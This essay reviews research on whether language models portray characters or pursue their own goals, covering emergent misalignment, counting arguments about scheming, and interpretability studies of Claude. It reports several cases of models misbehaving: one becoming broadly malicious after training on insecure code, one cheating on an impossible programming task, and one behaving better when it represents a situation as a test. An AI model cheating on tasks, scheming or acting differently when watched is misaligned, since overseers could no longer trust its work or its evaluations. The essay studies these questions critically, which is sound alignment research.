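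"The Persona Selection Model" starts from how developers train a language model. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it by or about people. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a network needs information about what each of them wants. Post-training then adjusts the network on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, this mostly refines a character that the network could already portray.

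Marks and colleagues freely ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, but are more cautious about ascribing them to the network. Readers similarly say that Hamlet hesitates without supposing that anything in the printed text hesitates. Unlike Hamlet, the Assistant can affect the world, because software may carry out the commands in its text. Its goals therefore matter in practice, even if there is no second agent behind it.

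### Selection without a selector

The best-known evidence for the model is a surprising result called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it also began to say it wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that the training made some characters more probable than others. The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of character and multiplies each kind's starting weight by the chance that it would insert a security flaw unasked.

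| Character | Weight before | Chance of inserting the flaw | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.257 |
| Careless programmer | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.457 |
| Saboteur | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.286 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.035, gives the new weights. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have been about equally likely to supply it, so the weights would hardly have changed. Researchers found the same contrast in real models, where training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the prompts explicitly requested it.

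The example shows that "selecting a persona" can mean multiplying and dividing, though a network need not store anything like this table. Marks and colleagues think the evidence counts against the strictest version of the idea, in which training only reweights characters.

The explanation may be too flexible. When the post appeared on a forum as *The persona selection model*, one commenter argued that it could have explained the opposite result just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A reply pointed out that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, and that the theory predicts only an increase in malicious behaviour. In the table, the saboteur's weight rises fourteenfold, although the careless programmer ends up with more weight.

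The commenter found another result harder to explain away. A model trained to use outdated bird names began answering as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Even so, the commenter was right to ask for predictions made before the results are known.

### A monster, an engine or a switch

At the opposite extreme from the shoggoth is what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view. On this view, the network runs characters as a simulator runs a simulated world, and has no goals of its own. Between the two is the router view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching characters. (This has nothing to do with the routers in mixture-of-experts layers.)

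| View | What pursues goals | What researchers should find inside |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | Machinery for portraying characters, perhaps with a simple filter on the output |
| Router | The characters and, in a limited sense, the switching rule | A simple mechanism that changes the character and whose effects follow from what training rewarded |
| Shoggoth | The network itself | Machinery for pursuing goals that does not belong to any character and can override them |

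Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It could learn to estimate the probability that a user is bored, and to switch to a different character whenever the estimate rises above 0.6. The system would then tend to hold people's attention even if none of its characters wanted to, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

These views can imply different things about what happens inside a model even when its output is identical. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. A commenter on the forum proposed training a probe on ordinary deception by the Assistant and checking whether it also detects the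 switch. If it didn't, a safety check for lying could miss a system that misleads people without portraying a liar.

Marks and colleagues also consider characters who play other characters, and stories that turn out badly although nobody in them intends it. An assistant might be sincerely helpful at first and later become corrupt because the network is continuing a familiar kind of plot. Patterns of storytelling would then explain the change, and the Assistant would have no secret plan to find.

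### A place to keep a goal

If a shoggoth had its own goals, the network would have to represent them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against expecting the network to represent them in a separate place. They were responding to Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. One argument in the report is that many goals would lead to scheming, while an honest system needs fairly specific ones, so training is more likely to produce a schemer.

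Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of this reasoning, to show that counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training will produce. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. By the same reasoning, the network should have failed on new sums, but such networks succeed.

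One could try to rescue the argument by treating goals as special. If a network had a "goal slot", its contents might vary freely while the rest of the machinery stayed the same. A navigation app has such a slot in its destination field. When the user changes "station" to "airport", the same program finds the new route. A driver who has only memorised a list of turns has no such field. Both reach the station on an ordinary day, but if a road were closed, the app could find another route and the driver's list would no longer work.

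Belrose and Pope expect training to produce something closer to the list of turns, because machinery that can serve any goal has to keep information the current goal doesn't need. Their position, which they call goal reductionism, is that talk of goals only summarises patterns in behaviour, a view they associate with Dennett. In a later forum reply, Belrose called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some form of counting argument.

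Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit objective may not describe what a system does. In their example, a language model proposes plans for a hospital and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose the classifier estimates a 2 per cent risk for operating as usual, 1 per cent for operating with extra checks, and 0.1 per cent for cleaning the operating theatre for ever without operating. If the language model proposes enough plans, the system will choose endless cleaning. A person determined to avoid lawsuits might blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery. Belrose and Pope see no reason for the classifier to favour blackmail, since it learned only what separates safe from risky medical plans in its data. Calling its score an "objective" makes it easy to imagine something that wants the score to be low.

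Commenters on the essay raised two objections to the parody. The first was that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones do, so counting settings instead of functions predicts that networks will handle new sums. The second was that counting settings doesn't rule out scheming, because a capable schemer would give correct answers in training whatever its goal. Good performance is therefore little evidence of which goal it has.

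Another commenter described a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. It learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed this. The program couldn't pretend, however, so this doesn't answer the worry about schemers. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, takes up the same form of argument.

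### Is this an objection to a homunculus?

Belrose and Pope mock speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives. An actress who has goals, understands her audience and deceives it might explain why a system betrayed its users, but she wouldn't explain how a network can have goals or deceive anyone, just as Sober's parasite doesn't explain digestion.

But the shoggoth hypothesis, like Sober's example of little men in the head, may be false and still be meaningful. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, starting from random weights and without any human games. Nobody trained these networks to imitate people, so whatever they do to win doesn't come from portraying a character.

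The case against a goal slot is different, because a slot needn't be intelligent. A thermostat's dial stores a goal, and turning it changes the temperature the heating maintains. A goal representation in a network could be just as real and have just as little agency. To show that one exists, researchers would have to change it and find that many kinds of behaviour shifted towards the new goal, including detours the network had not been trained on. Belrose and Pope's argument about efficiency makes this result less likely but can't rule it out.

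### A preference outside the Assistant's turn

Marks and colleagues looked for signs of an agent in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that breaks off just before the result of a coin flip. Heads means Claude must solve a probability problem, which it likes, and tails means it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, some with the sides swapped, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas the base model (the network before post-training) usually gave both results about the same probability.

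The experiment's result could mean that the network itself has preferences, as the shoggoth view holds, that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text, or that the network has learned to predict that stories will turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Dumas suggests that the persona steers the text even outside its turn. The experiment counts against the idea that post-trained models still only predict text as they did before post-training, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from.

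In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue formatting. The model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. They count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, since the network showed no aims of its own when it had no Assistant to portray. But a hidden agent with no reason to act would produce the same result, so anyone who believes in one should say when it would reveal itself.

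### Reactions that appear before the reply

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made a related comparison by applying the Jacobian lens to a post-trained model and its base model. In the post-trained model, reactions that suit the Assistant, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still processing the user's message. The paper describes this as the J-space acquiring the Assistant's "point of view".

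This can happen without an inner reader reacting to the message. In post-training, the Assistant's reply follows the user's message, so training can strengthen any earlier computation that improves the reply. Claude's rhyme features at the line break are a similar case. The finding also makes leakage a slightly better explanation of the coin result, because it shows that Assistant-like patterns are active during the user's turn. Removing those patterns would directly test whether the model still favours "heads" without them.

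Other words in the post-trained model's J-space look like comments on its own behaviour. "Fictional" appeared when it played a character other than Claude, "but" when researchers began its reply with words that went against its preferences, and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought as instructed. Dehaene and Naccache distinguish making information widely available from monitoring oneself. They conclude that the base model already has a workspace but doesn't seem to monitor itself, and they consider the appearance of the Assistant's perspective one of the paper's most arresting results. People often write "damn" after a failure, so the word is reasonable evidence that the model represents the failure. To show that it monitors itself in a stronger sense, researchers would need to find that removing this information makes it worse at correcting its mistakes.

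Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing those representations largely undid the improvement. This is causal evidence that training gave the model representations that affected the Assistant's conduct, which is very different from giving it an inner adviser.

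### Looking for emotions with human words

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied a more specific part of the Assistant's character in "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model". According to *The Anthropic Problem*, a newsletter post that criticises the study from a psychologist's perspective, they compiled 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "proud", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each emotion. They recorded the activations for each emotion, then found the same patterns in Claude's own conversations.

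When Claude repeatedly failed at an impossible programming task, the pattern for "desperation" became active. Strengthening that pattern made the model cheat more, and weakening it made the model cheat less. The study uses the term "functional emotions" and treats Claude as a character written by the underlying model, distinct from it as a character in a novel is distinct from the author. It describes the representations as organised in a way that "echoes human psychology", a weaker claim than saying they work like a person's emotions.

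*The Anthropic Problem* accepts the data but objects that a search with a list of human emotion words will find human emotions, whatever else is there. Suppose a pattern has a strength of 3 in the direction for "desperation" and 4 in a perpendicular direction that no word on the list describes. The search would report desperation, though that accounts for only 36 per cent of the pattern's squared length. Researchers could check for this by looking for patterns without a list and testing whether these predict cheating better than the emotion patterns do.

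The objection doesn't explain away the causal result, since choosing a label can't make a model cheat. The post suggests instead that training has conditioned the model to avoid failure, and that "desperation" is closer to a trauma response. It reports no experiment that would separate the two accounts, and "trauma" is also borrowed from human psychology. Conditioning alone also leaves it unclear why a pattern found in stories about desperate characters should affect cheating on a programming task. We would expect that link if the network uses some of the same representations for the Assistant as for people in stories.

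Another claim in the post is that the distinction between author and character is a convenient way to avoid taking Claude's states seriously. The post is correct that calling a state "the character's" doesn't change what the state causes. But a pattern that is active when Claude writes about someone else's desperation can't, by itself, show that anyone is desperate. The experiments show that the pattern influences the Assistant's behaviour, but they don't settle whether anything feels desperate.

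### A character, a selection and a selector

The evidence that networks represent characters is strong. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by steering one feature. That feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable people in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It was already present in the base model, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the Assistant look more like a familiar character than it is. Post-training creates some new features, though in one study fewer than 1 per cent of features were new.

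Evidence also suggests that context affects which character a model portrays. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations could move a model away from its usual Assistant-like activations. Chen and colleagues found that instructions, examples and training could strengthen or weaken the directions for traits such as "evil". But these findings don't show that a separate part of the model selects the character, because every layer may help determine what sort of person is speaking.

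Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space contained words such as "fake" in some safety tests, and that removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had been hidden. It is hard to tell from this whether the model switches characters when it represents the situation as a test or portrays one complicated character who behaves better when watched.

None of these experiments has found an agent that does the selecting. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether one could develop as developers do more post-training, which gives a network more opportunity to learn to pursue goals without relying on characters. They saw no sign of this in 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe that as an intuitive impression.

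### Five questions about the agent behind the mask

"Selects a persona" can refer to a change in the probabilities of different characters or to a rule for switching between them, but "the shoggoth decides" doesn't yet refer to any operation.

If we described the Assistant only as a set of activation directions, we would be less likely to predict that training a model on outdated bird names also leads to outdated geography. The word "character" is useful because we know which traits tend to go together in a character. If we drop the shoggoth, the supposed inner agent behind the Assistant, we lose the prediction that the network will one day stop portraying the Assistant and pursue its own aims, but those who defend the idea have to say under what conditions this would happen.

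A switch that compares a boredom estimate with a limit doesn't need to understand people, though whatever produces the estimate may need some of that understanding. An author who understands every character is a homunculus until someone explains that understanding in simpler terms. Marks and colleagues reintroduce this author when they attribute strange mistakes to the network "trying" and failing to simulate the Assistant.

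Experiments that steer or remove representations of traits, emotions and principles show that models use them. Researchers could similarly test for a stored goal that could redirect behaviour as a whole by replacing it with another and seeing whether the model finds new ways to reach the new goal.

The comparison with people correctly suggested that some traits would spread together from narrow training. The comparison fails when Claude Haiku 4.5 is asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model works out that the equation is correct, answers that it is incorrect, then apologises and says that it is correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to conflicting information about the Assistant. They may be right, but the theory is hard to test because it can explain any mistake a person wouldn't make as the model portraying the Assistant badly.
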